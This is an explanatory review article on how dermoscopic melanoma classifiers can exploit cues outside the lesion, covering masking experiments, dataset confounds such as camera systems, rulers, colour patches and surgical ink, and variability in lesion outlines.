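# Skin-Cancer Image Classifiers and the Skin Around the Lesion: Shortcuts and Possible Missed Signs of Melanoma

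## What a dermoscopic classifier sees, and how it can learn the wrong cue

A dermoscopic classifier is a computer program that takes a magnified photograph of a spot on the skin and returns a score for how likely the spot is to be melanoma. Researchers build one by training a neural network on thousands of such photographs and their diagnoses. The photographs also show the surrounding skin and often a ruler, some ink or the dark rim of the lens. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) blacked out the spot and found that networks could still pick out melanomas far better than chance, so the information must come from the rest of the picture. It could be an accident of how the photographs were taken, which would make the classifier untrustworthy, or a trace of disease in normal-looking skin that dermatologists have been missing.

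### Melanoma, moles and the dermatoscope

Melanoma is a cancer of the melanocytes, the cells that make the skin's pigment. A mole, or nevus, is a benign growth of the same cells, so the two can look very similar. Melanoma makes up about 1 percent of skin cancers diagnosed in the United States but causes the most deaths of any skin cancer, according to *Melanoma*, from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). SEER's *Statistics at a Glance*, from the US National Cancer Institute, gives estimates of 112,000 new cases and 8,510 deaths for 2026. A surgeon can cure an early melanoma by cutting it out. The difficulty is finding it early without also removing many harmless moles.

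In dermoscopy, a doctor looks at the lesion, the visible spot being examined, through a lit magnifier that enlarges it about ten times. Oil, gel or disinfectant on the skin makes the horny outer layer translucent, and many newer instruments get the same effect from polarised light. This reveals structures below the surface, such as meshes of pigment, dots, streaks and small vessels. The Cochrane review *Dermoscopy, with and without visual inspection, for the diagnosis of melanoma* (2018) estimated that doctors examining patients in person catch 92 percent of melanomas with dermoscopy and 76 percent by eye alone, assuming they wrongly flag one benign lesion in five with either method.

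Dermatologists have turned these structures into scoring rules. The oldest mnemonic, ABCD, was for the naked eye: asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variegation, and a diameter above 6 mm. As Kittler (2021), in *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma*, recounts, dermoscopists later borrowed the name for a rule of their own, in which D stands for differential structures. The examiner gives 0 to 2 points for asymmetry, 0 to 8 for the number of eighths of the border where the pigment stops abruptly, 1 to 6 for the number of colours, and 1 to 5 for the number of different structures. The total is

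score = 1.3 × A + 0.1 × B + 0.5 × C + 0.5 × D

and runs from 1.0 to 8.9. One melanoma in Nachbar, Stolz and colleagues (1994), in *The ABCD rule of dermatoscopy*, had A = 2, B = 3, C = 5 and D = 4, which comes to 7.4. Anything above 5.45 counted as melanoma, and anything between 4.75 and 5.45 as suspicious.

The other common rule is the 7-point checklist of 1998. De Rosa, Russo and colleagues, in *Seven Point Checklist*, list three major criteria worth two points each: an atypical pigment network, a blue-white veil and an atypical pattern of vessels. Four minor criteria are worth one point each: irregular streaks, irregular dots or globules, irregular blotches, and regression structures (scar-like white areas or bluish peppering). A lesion is suspicious if it scores at least three points.

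Every item on both lists lies inside the lesion or along its edge, so neither rule gives a point for the skin next to it. Doctors also ask about the patient's age and whether the spot has changed, and many look for what Kittler describes as the "ugly duckling", the one mole that differs from all the others on the same person.

### From labelled images to a score

Kawahara and Hamarneh (2019), in *Visual Diagnosis of Dermatological Disorders*, describe the building of a classifier as a search for the smallest error. For a network with a fixed design, the search is for the parameters

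θ* = argmin Σ E(φ(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its diagnosis, φ the network, θ the network's adjustable numbers (often millions of them) and E a measure of how wrong the output is, the "loss". A common choice for E is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. A melanoma with a score of 0.9 then adds 0.11 to the total, and a melanoma with a score of 0.1 adds 2.3. Training goes through the images in small batches and shifts all the adjustable numbers a little in whichever direction lowers the total.

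The formula has no term for the lesion, so a pixel in the corner of the frame can lower the error as effectively as one in the middle of the tumour if its value correlates with the diagnosis.

Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the whole image and pass the results through further layers of filters to detect edges and colours, then larger patterns. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, used a standard one, VGG16. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, runs it through thirteen convolutional layers and three final layers, and gives probabilities for benign and malignant that add up to one. Nauta and colleagues reused the filters from a network already trained on other images and trained only the final layers on skin images. Foundation models take this approach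 much further. Their developers first train a large network on a huge and varied set of images, mostly without diagnoses, and then adapt it to particular tasks with a smaller labelled set. This second step still minimises error on labelled photographs, so the model can still learn an accidental cue from them.

The training labels are also imperfect. The most trusted ones come from pathologists, who examine the excised lesion under a microscope, but Kittler describes agreement among pathologists as low to moderate, with most of the disagreement over small or flat lesions. A classifier trained on their diagnoses inherits some of that uncertainty.

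### How to measure a classifier

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that a test flags, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that it does not flag. In the study by Nachbar and colleagues, the ABCD rule flagged 64 of 69 melanomas, a sensitivity of 92.8 percent, and cleared 93 of 103 moles, a specificity of 90.3 percent. Both figures depend on the cut-off. The five missed melanomas all scored above 4.75, so the lower cut-off would have caught them, but it would also have flagged any moles that scored between the two cut-offs.

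The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. It doesn't depend on a cut-off, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose a classifier gives three melanomas the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four moles the scores 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a cut-off at 0.5, its sensitivity is 2/3 and its specificity is 3/4. The melanoma has the higher score in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of a melanoma and a mole (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

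All these numbers depend on the lesions tested as much as on the test. De Rosa and colleagues, for example, give the 7-point checklist a sensitivity of 95 percent at the threshold of three points, and 85 to 93 percent for a revised version in which a single criterion is enough. The revised version is looser, so with the same readings of the same lesions it would catch at least as many melanomas. The figures must therefore come from different lesions or different readers.

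### Where the images come from

Much of the research draws on three public collections. One of them, the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, began as a teaching CD-ROM that came with a textbook. Kawahara and Hamarneh count 1,011 cases in it, of which 252 are melanomas, a higher proportion than any ordinary clinic would see. Bissoto and colleagues got an AUC of 0.917 using only the 7-point scores that accompany 872 of its images. 157 German dermatologists had achieved 0.67 on a hundred images from another collection. The images and the readers differ, so the gap proves little by itself, but Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the Atlas's editors chose many of its cases as good examples for students, which seems likely.

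The ISIC Archive, from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, is larger and less orderly. It merges databases from several leading clinical centres, which used different devices. It held 13,786 dermoscopic images in February 2018, nearly all of them moles or melanomas, and more than 23,000 when Bissoto and colleagues wrote in 2019.

HAM10000, which is also available through the ISIC Archive, is the best documented of the three. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset*, assembled its 10,015 images from twenty years of work at two places, the dermatology department of the Medical University of Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. They report the diagnoses separately for each source:

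| Source and main equipment | Images | Melanomas | Moles | Confirmed by pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland practice, DermLite dermatoscopes | 2,259 | 342 | 803 | 100% |
| Vienna, scanned film slides | 439 | 67 | 350 | 100% |
| Vienna, DermLite FOTO camera | 3,363 | 680 | 1,832 | 77.1% |
| Vienna, MoleMax HD system | 3,954 | 24 | 3,720 | 1.2% |

The last row stands out because it has thousands of moles and hardly any melanomas. Doctors in Vienna use the MoleMax system to follow high-risk patients, most of whom have many moles, and the curators accepted a mole as benign if it had not changed over three visits or a year and a half. About 55 percent of the moles in the table come from MoleMax, while about 98 percent of the melanomas come from other sources. A program that ignored the lesion and gave MoleMax pictures a low score and all others a high one would therefore have an AUC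 of about 0.77 for melanoma against moles, counting ties as half.

It is unclear whether a real network can recognise the machine. Tschandl and colleagues cropped the MoleMax images to the standard size, centred the lesions where necessary and corrected the colour of some pictures by hand, which may have removed part of the machine's signature. But training on these data would still favour a network that could recognise it, and other images contain cruder cues. In the ISIC images that Nauta and colleagues downloaded, coloured calibration patches appeared next to 46 percent of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones.

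The skin around a lesion can also be a clue to the clinic. Tschandl and colleagues say the Queensland patients typically had severe chronic sun damage, with sun spots and widened vessels that often show at the edge of the picture. The team deliberately kept these features in because doctors see them in practice. Of the 327 images of actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease, two early growths that sunlight usually causes, 295 came from Queensland. Sun damage around a lesion is therefore a medical fact about the patient and, in this collection, also a fairly good sign of which practice took the picture.

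### What makes a cue a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. It could also have sorted the training pictures by shape or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in those pictures showed which of the three rules the researchers intended.

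Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network would resist this shortcut by design, since its filters treat every position alike. But it could still learn to use a ruler in a photograph as a cue, because its filters can detect the ruler wherever it lies. Their medical example is closer to melanoma classification. A classifier detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals.

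Researchers usually test a classifier by splitting one collection at random into training and test images. Any accidental link between camera and diagnosis then appears in both sets, so a classifier that relies on it can still score well. An external test, which uses images from a hospital or device that supplied no training data, is much better at exposing the link, unless the new images happen to share it.

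In skin-cancer classification, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but does not do so reliably elsewhere, whether or not dermatologists use it. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine we may want a machine to do better than people, which may require it to use cues that people do not.

### Four kinds of information outside the lesion

Once the lesion is out of play, the information that remains in a dermoscopic image is of four kinds.

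A classifier can learn the wrong cue from artifacts and camera traces in the image. *An Overview of Melanoma Detection in Dermoscopy Images* (Mishra and Celebi, 2016) lists ink, bubbles, ruler marks, date markers, colour charts and dark edges. The colour cast and sharpness of a particular camera are other possible cues. A ruler has no biological connection with melanoma, so if it predicts melanoma at all, that is because of who uses rulers and when they use them.

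The image also shows the lesion's size and position, and most ways of hiding the lesion leave these visible. A black shape cut to the lesion's outline still shows how irregular the border is, and a black rectangle over the lesion still shows roughly how wide it is. Size is a sign of melanoma, since melanomas tend to be larger than moles, but a lesion's size in the image also depends on framing. The Vienna database includes images of the same lesion at several magnifications, so the same width in pixels can correspond to different widths in millimetres.

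Context cues are real properties of the patient or the skin that change the probability of a diagnosis without being part of the tumour. A doctor may reasonably consider sun damage, the most obvious example, but how much weight it deserves can differ between Queensland and Vienna. It is also more informative about the patient than about a particular lesion, so it cannot help a doctor decide which of two neighbouring lesions on the same sun-damaged back to remove.

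The last possibility is a tumour-related change in the skin beyond the visible border. Melanoma cells may have spread past the edge of the pigment, which pathologists call subclinical extension, or normal-looking skin around the tumour may carry genetic or cellular alterations, known as field change. A network that picked up either would have found a sign that doctors overlook. Bissoto and colleagues thought it unlikely that anything meaningful remained in the uncovered parts of their images, because they contained nothing that the medical scoring rules could score. But those rules list only the signs dermatologists already use, so they cannot rule out others.

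Only artifacts and camera traces are plainly spurious. Size, context and hidden tumour change could each help with diagnosis, and researchers cannot distinguish the four by AUC alone. They have to remove or alter one kind of cue at a time and see how the score changes. For hidden tumour change, they also need microscopic and genetic evidence that the surrounding skin contains something to detect.

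## Covering the lesion, then covering the skin

Hiding part of the picture is the most direct way to find out where a classifier gets its information. Researchers lay a mask, usually a plain black shape, over the lesion in every photograph, train a network on what is left, and measure its AUC on other photographs masked the same way. They can also black out everything except the lesion. Researchers have found AUCs well above 0.5 with the lesion hidden, which means that the background carries information about the diagnosis. They have also found good AUCs with the background hidden, so a classifier can manage without that information.

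### Four versions of every photograph

For their 2019 experiment, Bissoto and colleagues prepared four versions of each image. The first was the whole photograph. In the second, they blackened every pixel inside the lesion's border, leaving the skin and a black silhouette. In the third, they covered the silhouette with a black rectangle just large enough to hide it, which removed the irregular border but still showed the lesion's width and height. In the fourth, they tried to hide the size too by enlarging each rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70 percent of the 299-by-299 image, and centring it on the lesion.

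Bissoto and colleagues trained a separate Inception-v4 network for each version, starting each time from a convolutional network already trained on a large collection of general photographs. The 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive showed melanomas, moles and seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless warty growths. They split these images at random ten times, training on 70 percent and testing on the rest. In a harder test, they trained on all the ISIC images and tested on 872 from the Atlas. The Atlas has no hand-drawn borders, so they used a segmentation network to outline the lesions.

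The 2019 paper has the results only as charts, but three of its four authors printed the figures a year later. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, list these average AUCs:

| What the network sees | Trained and tested on ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on the Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Skin and the lesion's silhouette | 0.773 | 0.723 |
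| Background around a tight box | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| Background around a box of about 70 percent | 0.711 | 0.715 |

The standard deviation over the ten runs was never more than 0.018, so chance cannot explain an AUC of 0.711. As a check, Bissoto and colleagues also trained and tested on all-black images, and the AUC was 0.5, as expected.

Enlarging the box lowered the networks' AUC by 0.06 on ISIC but did not lower it on the Atlas. The drop on ISIC is hard to interpret because the larger box hides more information about the lesion's size and also more of the skin. Except around the largest lesions, it covers the skin right next to the border, where stray tumour cells would most plausibly be. It leaves mostly the rim of the photograph visible, where dark corners and rulers tend to be. The AUC of 0.711 is therefore good evidence that the rim is informative, but it reveals little about the skin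 beside the tumour.

Two results also made Bissoto and colleagues suspicious of networks that were shown the lesion. The Atlas grades its cases by difficulty, and on the hardest ones the networks did about as well with the lesion hidden as with it visible. On ISIC images, networks given only a map of the lesion's dermoscopic structures, such as streaks and globules, did worse than networks given only the skin around the lesion or around the tight box. However, the maps were crude, because they marked where a structure was but not whether it was typical or atypical, a distinction the 7-point checklist uses to assign points.

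### Why beating the dermatologists proves little

Bissoto and colleagues called the result shocking and pointed out that networks given images with the lesion covered had beaten the 0.67 scored by 157 German dermatologists. But the dermatologists had answered an electronic questionnaire about 100 whole images, 80 of moles and 20 of melanomas, while the networks classified different images, including some of keratoses. The networks had also trained on about 1,800 images from the same collection as their test images, so they could learn patterns specific to that collection, such as which kinds of lesion its contributors photographed with a ruler. A dermatologist has no way of knowing these patterns and no use for them in a clinic. Testing on the Atlas removes most of this advantage, but the Atlas has its own unusual selection of cases, so the networks' 0.715 there is no more comparable with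 the dermatologists' 0.67 on 100 ISIC images.

The experiment also cannot show whether an ordinary classifier relies on the background. A network trained on images with the lesion boxed out can learn only from the background and the box, so it will use any weak cue it finds there. A network trained on whole images can reduce its error much faster by using the lesion, and may barely use the background. Masking and retraining therefore measures the information available in the visible pixels. To find out whether an existing classifier relies on that information, researchers have to test it on altered images without retraining it.

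### What the box gives away

Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025) objected in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks* that a black box over the lesion still shows its size, and that melanomas tend to fill more of the frame than benign lesions. To test size alone, they used a segmentation network to outline the lesions in 10,426 ISIC images and took the share of each image inside the box as its melanoma score, so a box covering 40 percent of the image scored 0.4. With no classifier involved, this score had an AUC of 0.715. Using the share inside the lesion's outline instead gave 0.722.

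With a minimum box of 70 percent, size alone still reached 0.622. The minimum hides the size of small and medium lesions, but Bissoto and colleagues left larger boxes as they were, so box size still distinguished lesions that nearly filled the frame. Bolelli and colleagues found that a rule based on this difference, with a cut-off from a separate set of images, flagged 40 percent of melanomas and 17 percent of other lesions. Bissoto and colleagues also centred each box on the lesion and let it run off the edge of the picture, so the box showed where the lesion lay.

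The silhouette is even more informative. Bolelli and colleagues trained two networks only on black-and-white outlines, with AUCs of 0.802 and 0.850. Their training set was far larger than Bissoto's, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but an AUC of 0.773 from an image that includes the silhouette can be explained without the skin.

Bolelli and colleagues conclude from this that the 2019 experiments are "insufficient to prove the presence of biases in the ISIC dataset", but say they cannot rule them out. None of their own networks trained on the background alone, so they did not test the claim they were disputing. The obvious test is to keep the boxes and remove the real background. If the boxes fully explained the AUC, it would not change.

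Bissoto and colleagues had already done this in the 2020 paper, which Bolelli and colleagues do not cite. They averaged all the training images pixel by pixel and replaced everything outside the lesion with this average, in both the training and test images. Then they added the black boxes and retrained the same network on the same splits. The images could now differ only in the box. The AUC fell from 0.711 to 0.598 with the 70 percent box and from 0.771 to 0.670 with the tight box. On the Atlas, it fell from 0.715 to 0.641 with the 70 percent box.

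So both sides are partly right. The geometry of the box alone gives 0.598, close to the 0.622 that Bolelli and colleagues got from size on a different set of images. The real background accounts for the rest of the score, and some of its contribution carries over from ISIC to the Atlas.

It is tempting to go further and say that, of the 21 points above chance, ten come from geometry and eleven from the background. AUC points do not add up like this. Suppose that each cue produces a score with a bell-shaped distribution, equally wide for melanomas and benign lesions, and that the two cues are independent once the diagnosis is known. If z is the point on the standard normal curve with a proportion of the curve equal to the AUC below it, then

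z²(both cues) = z²(geometry) + z²

Background and geometry together give an AUC of 0.711, which corresponds to a z of 0.556. Geometry alone gives an AUC of 0.598, which corresponds to a z of 0.248. Assuming the two cues don't overlap, the background alone would have a z of √(0.556² − 0.248²) = 0.498, which is an AUC of 0.69. By this estimate, the background alone is 19 points above chance and geometry alone is 10 points above, but the two together are only 21 points above chance, less than the sum of 29. The estimate for the background would be different if the cues overlap.

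They probably do overlap. To see what their networks had learned, Bissoto and colleagues chose an image and found the others that the network represented most similarly. Networks trained on boxed images grouped them largely by the lesion's size and position. One of these networks, given only boxes on the average background, grouped together images whose originals contained coloured calibration patches, although the patches were not in its input. The lesions in those images apparently lay toward the left of the frame, perhaps because the photographer had made room for the patch. In the ISIC images that Nauta and colleagues downloaded, the patches appeared only next to benign lesions, so a network can use the position of a box in place of the patch as a sign that the lesion is benign.

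A lesion's size in the frame also depends on the magnification, so a network that relied on it could give a different answer if the doctor zoomed in. Bolelli and colleagues suggest that melanomas fill the frame partly because they are hard to fit into it. Size could therefore be a shortcut, even though it sounds like a medical cue.

The objection weakens the 2019 result, because most of the information the networks extracted from the silhouettes, and much of what they extracted from the tight boxes, could be geometric. But the objection doesn't refute the claim that the background of these images predicts the diagnosis.

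### Blacking out the skin instead

Bolelli and colleagues also cropped each image so that the lesion filled 80 percent of it, which made the lesions appear the same size and removed most of the background. One of their networks then had an AUC of 0.972, compared with 0.967 on whole images, and the other had 0.955, compared with 0.957. When the image shows the lesion well, a classifier seems to need neither the lesion's size nor much of its surroundings.

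Other groups removed the surroundings altogether. Mahbod, Tschandl and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation*, trained a small convolutional network, EfficientNetB0, on 2,150 images from the ISIC 2017 challenge and tested it on 600 others, 117 of which showed melanomas. They trained with hand-drawn lesion borders and tested twice, once with hand-drawn borders and once with borders from a segmentation network. Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag, in *Crop it, but not too much*, trained VGG16 on 7,818 images of melanomas and moles from the ISIC 2018 challenge. They divided the images into ten parts and used each part once as the test set. All their borders came from a segmentation network.

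| What the network sees | Mahbod and colleagues, hand-drawn borders in the test | Mahbod and colleagues, automatic borders in the test | Nunnari and colleagues, automatic borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.944 |
| Lesion at its original scale, the rest black | 0.825 | 0.790 | 0.936 |
| Image cropped to the lesion, skin visible | 0.864 | 0.871 | 0.961 |
| Image cropped to the lesion, the rest black | 0.875 | 0.850 | 0.915 |
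| Image cropped with a margin, skin visible | 0.894 | 0.887 | 0.958 |

The numbers can be compared within a column but not between the two studies, because only Mahbod and colleagues included keratoses among the benign lesions. The margins also differ, because Mahbod and colleagues enlarged the lesion's mask by a factor of 1.4 and Nunnari and colleagues by a factor of 1.1.

When Mahbod and colleagues blacked out the skin and left the lesion at its original scale, the AUC fell by almost five points, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.02). When they also enlarged the lesion to fill the frame, the network did as well as it had on whole images. The extra detail in the lesion made up for whatever the background had contributed. The best version, with a margin of skin around the lesion, beat the whole image by two points, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

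Comparing the two versions cropped to the lesion isolates the effect of the skin better, because the lesion is the same size in both and only the skin in the corners differs. With hand-drawn borders, the AUC was a point higher without the skin. With automatic borders, Mahbod and colleagues lost two points without it, and Nunnari and colleagues lost almost five, with specificity falling from 94.7 to 84.5 percent. If removing the skin caused these losses, better borders should not have helped. At least part of the loss more likely occurred because automatic masks sometimes cut off a piece of the lesion that the network would have used. Nunnari and colleagues mention imprecise segmentation as a possible cause of their losses in uncropped images. For the cropped images, they prefer the explanation that a network needs some ordinary skin in the image to classify a lesion as a mole.

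A third possible explanation is that visible skin may have made it easier for the classifier to recognise the camera. Their dataset has 1,113 melanomas and 6,705 moles, exactly the numbers in HAM10000, where more than half the mole images and hardly any of the melanoma images came from one camera system.

Nunnari and colleagues also hid the outer 30 percent of the picture, roughly the part that Bissoto and colleagues' large box leaves visible. The AUC barely moved, from 0.944 to 0.940. This is compatible with a bias at the border, although they thought otherwise. Removing the background is a very insensitive test of whether it is informative when the picture still contains the lesion. By the formula above, a background that gives an AUC of 0.69 on its own adds only about 0.01 to a classifier that already has an AUC of 0.93, and their results varied by about that much from one tenth of the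 data to the next. In an earlier run on the same images, reported in *The Effects of Masking in Melanoma Image Classification with CNNs*, Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag (2021) had found a significant loss from the same mask, with AUC falling from 0.948 to 0.937 and accuracy from 90.9 to 88.2 percent.

### The same test on images from elsewhere

If the background holds shortcuts, hiding it should lower accuracy somewhat on familiar images and raise it somewhat on unfamiliar ones. Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* with ResNet50, another standard convolutional network. They trained it to tell melanomas from moles using images from either HAM10000 or ISIC 2017, which were either left whole or had everything outside the lesion removed. They repeated each training five times. They tested the network on 200 images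 from the collection used for training and 488 from other sources. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 50 percent.

| Training images | Test images | Whole image | Lesion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Same collection | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| HAM10000 | Other sources | 57.6% | 69.9% |
| ISIC 2017 | Same collection | 80.0% | 77.1% |
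| ISIC 2017 | Other sources | 77.6% | 78.2% |

The differences are all in the predicted direction, but the last is tiny, and the large one depends mostly on PH2, a collection from a Portuguese hospital. On PH2, the networks trained on HAM10000 got 63.2 percent with whole images and 84.4 percent with lesions only. On images from two German hospitals, the whole-image networks were ahead by five to six points, whichever collection they had trained on. Maron and colleagues suspect that bad masks caused this reversal, but they could not check the masks because nobody had drawn borders for those images by hand. The skin in the German images may also have contained information that helped the networks.

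PH2 allowed a test of the other type, without retraining. Most of its pictures have black corners. Maron and colleagues cropped the corners off and ran the same whole-image networks on the pictures again. For the networks trained on HAM10000, specificity rose from 30.9 to 65.8 percent, while sensitivity fell only from 95.5 to 93.5 percent. Because only the pictures changed, the result reflects what those networks were using. Cropping also changes the scale and may have cut off parts of some lesions, so the corners probably caused the low specificity, but this is not proven.

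The networks' AUC on the uncropped pictures was 0.894, which would not have revealed that their specificity was only 31 percent. They ranked the lesions quite well but gave most of the moles scores above the cut-off. A cue that raises every score in a collection by the same amount doesn't change the AUC, but it can cause many more moles to be classified as melanoma.

### Nobody agrees where the lesion ends

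All these experiments need an outline of the lesion, and the choice of outline can matter more than whether the surrounding skin is present. PH2 comes with outlines drawn by a dermatologist, and Maron and colleagues substituted these for the automatic ones. The two sets overlapped well, scoring 0.81 out of 1, but the balanced accuracy of the lesion-only networks trained on ISIC fell from 86.4 to 76.1 percent, nearly all because of false alarms. Maron and colleagues think that automatic outlines may share consistent features, such as smoother edges or a certain width of included skin, and that networks adapt to them.

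In one version, Mahbod and colleagues left the photograph complete and gave the network the mask as an extra layer. With hand-drawn masks, the AUC was 0.872, the same as without any mask. When they tested with automatic masks instead, the AUC fell to 0.812 and sensitivity fell from 58 to 37 percent. The photographs were the same in both tests, so the network must have been using diagnostic information from the masks.

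Human borders vary a great deal too. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *IMA++*, collected 17,684 outlines of lesions in the ISIC Archive, including 2,394 images for which two to five outlines exist. They measured agreement with the Dice coefficient,

Dice = 2 × shared area / (area of A + area of B)

which is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not touch. The median for a pair was 0.86 and the mean 0.78. For 236 images, about one in ten, the average was below 0.5, and in 23 images there were outlines that did not overlap at all, so the annotators had marked different places as the lesion.

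If two outlines with a Dice of 0.86 were circles with the same centre, the smaller would have 87 percent of the radius of the larger. On a lesion 10 mm across, that leaves a ring about 0.65 mm wide that one person marked as lesion and the other as surrounding skin. Abhishek and colleagues also cite earlier work in which expert dermatologists preferred tighter outlines. If researchers black out a lesion along a tight outline, some of its outer edge stays in the picture, and the network can use it.

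These errors matter more because they differ between melanomas and moles. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (2025) reports a significant association between agreement and malignancy (p < 0.001), and Abhishek and colleagues report that people agree less about the borders of malignant lesions. Masks will therefore tend to leave more pigment uncovered around melanomas, and a network trained on "skin only" could score above chance by detecting specks of tumour. A box covers the lesion more reliably than an outline, and a 70 percent box is more reliable still, so uncovered pigment is a less likely explanation for the last row of Bissoto's table than for the second.

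Masks may also reflect how people made them. In IMA++, some annotators traced a polygon, some clicked inside the lesion and let a program fill it, and others only approved an automatic outline. Outlines made with the fill program agreed well with each other but poorly with the rest. If one clinic used that program and also sent in more melanomas, the style of the mask would predict the diagnosis, much as a ruler might.

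### How to run the test properly

The mask has to be the same for melanomas and benign lesions so that a classifier cannot use it to tell them apart. One simple way is to crop a window of fixed size around the centre of each lesion, cover the middle of every window with the same disc, and leave out lesions that do not fit under it. This excludes the largest lesions, many of which are melanomas. Researchers can instead pair each melanoma with a benign lesion, overlay the two outlines, and hide the combined area in both pictures. In either case, they should repeat the average-background experiment as a control. With the real background gone, the AUC should be 0.5, and any excess measures how much the masks still help to identify melanomas.

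The mask also needs a margin beyond the drawn border, and IMA++ gives some idea of how wide it should be. For each pair of outlines, Abhishek and colleagues measured a near-maximum gap, the distance that 95 percent of border points do not exceed. Its median was 4.1 percent of the image diagonal and its mean 7.8 percent, or about 17 and 33 pixels in a 299 by 299 image. Testing a series of margins is more useful than testing one. If the AUC drops steeply over the first 20 or 30 pixels and then levels off near 0.5, the network was probably using the edge of the lesion. If the AUC stays up until the mask almost reaches the frame, the cue is in the rim of the image or spread across all the skin. Tumour cells just outside the visible border would lie in the strip that the margin hides, so a steep early drop could reflect either those cells or careless outlines, and someone would have to examine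 the strip under a microscope to tell which.

Ribeiro, Avila and Valle (2019), in *Handling Inter-Annotator Agreement for Automated Skin Lesion Segmentation*, suggest several simple ways of processing hand-drawn borders that may bring different annotators' outlines closer together. Processing every mask this way could also remove some of the differences in style.

Researchers should then run the test with both retrained networks and the original one. If a retrained network reaches 0.7 on the background and the original classifier scores 0.5 on the same masked images, the background contains useful information, but there is no sign that the original classifier uses it. However, a classifier that has never seen a black disc may respond to the disc itself, so its score can collapse for reasons unrelated to the missing lesion. Filling the hole with average skin instead of black helps, as does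 comparing the effect with that of covering an equally large patch elsewhere in the picture. Changing the background while leaving the lesion visible, as with the corners of PH2, is often more informative because the classifier still has the evidence it would normally have.

When researchers hide the skin, they should keep the lesion at the same scale in both versions of the image, since enlarging it improved Mahbod and colleagues' results by five points. They should also test with lesion borders from more than one source. Maron and colleagues saw a change of ten percentage points with a new set of outlines, and with only one source, a change like that could be mistaken for an effect of the skin.

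## Testing rulers, ink, colour patches and dark corners

Blacking out the skin removes rulers, ink, hair and sun damage all at once, so it cannot show which of them affects a classifier's score. To test them separately, researchers change one artifact and leave the lesion alone. They give a trained network two pictures of the same lesion, such as one with a ruler and one without, and compare the scores. The diagnosis is the same for both pictures, so any difference in score must come from the ruler or from something else that changed with it.

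### One lesion, two pictures

For each lesion, the effect of the artifact is

d = s(picture with the artifact) − s(picture without it)

where s is the network's melanoma score. The average of d over many lesions shows how far the artifact moves the scores and in which direction. For patients, it matters more how many lesions cross the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.4, a ruler that raises a mole's score from 0.35 to 0.45 causes a false alarm, while one that raises it from 0.05 to 0.3 changes nothing.

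Every way of making a pair of photographs with and without an artifact has a weakness. A doctor can photograph a lesion, draw on the skin and photograph it again, but the light or focus may change in between. A programmer can paste a ruler into an existing photograph, which keeps the rest of the picture identical, but the ruler may cover something important or look unlike a real one. Researchers can also erase a real artifact by inpainting, in which a program fills a hole in the picture with plausible skin, but this can leave a smudge that affects the network's score. To check for this, they can inpaint ordinary skin that never had an artifact, which should barely change the score.

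### Surgical ink

Doctors often mark a suspicious lesion with a violet pen before cutting it out. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how such marks affect a network that was already on the European market as a medical device. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. Winkler and colleagues photographed 130 lesions (107 moles and 23 melanomas) with and without gentian violet ink on the skin. They then made a third set by cropping the ink out of the pictures by hand.

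| Pictures | Melanomas flagged | Sensitivity | Moles wrongly flagged | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 of 23 | 95.7% | 17 of 107 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 of 23 | 100% | 58 of 107 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 100% | 3 of 107 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

With ink on the skin, the network wrongly classified 41 more moles as malignant, bringing the total to more than half of the moles in the study. It also detected one more melanoma, but that difference is too small to show that sensitivity improved. (These counts are calculated from the percentages.)

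The fair way to measure the effect of the ink is to compare the pictures without ink, which had 17 false alarms, with the inked ones, which had 58. The cropped pictures had only 3, but comparing those with the inked pictures exaggerates the effect of the ink, because cropping must have helped in some other way too. It removes the rest of the background and makes the lesion larger in the frame, and enlarging the lesion also helped the networks of Mahbod and colleagues.

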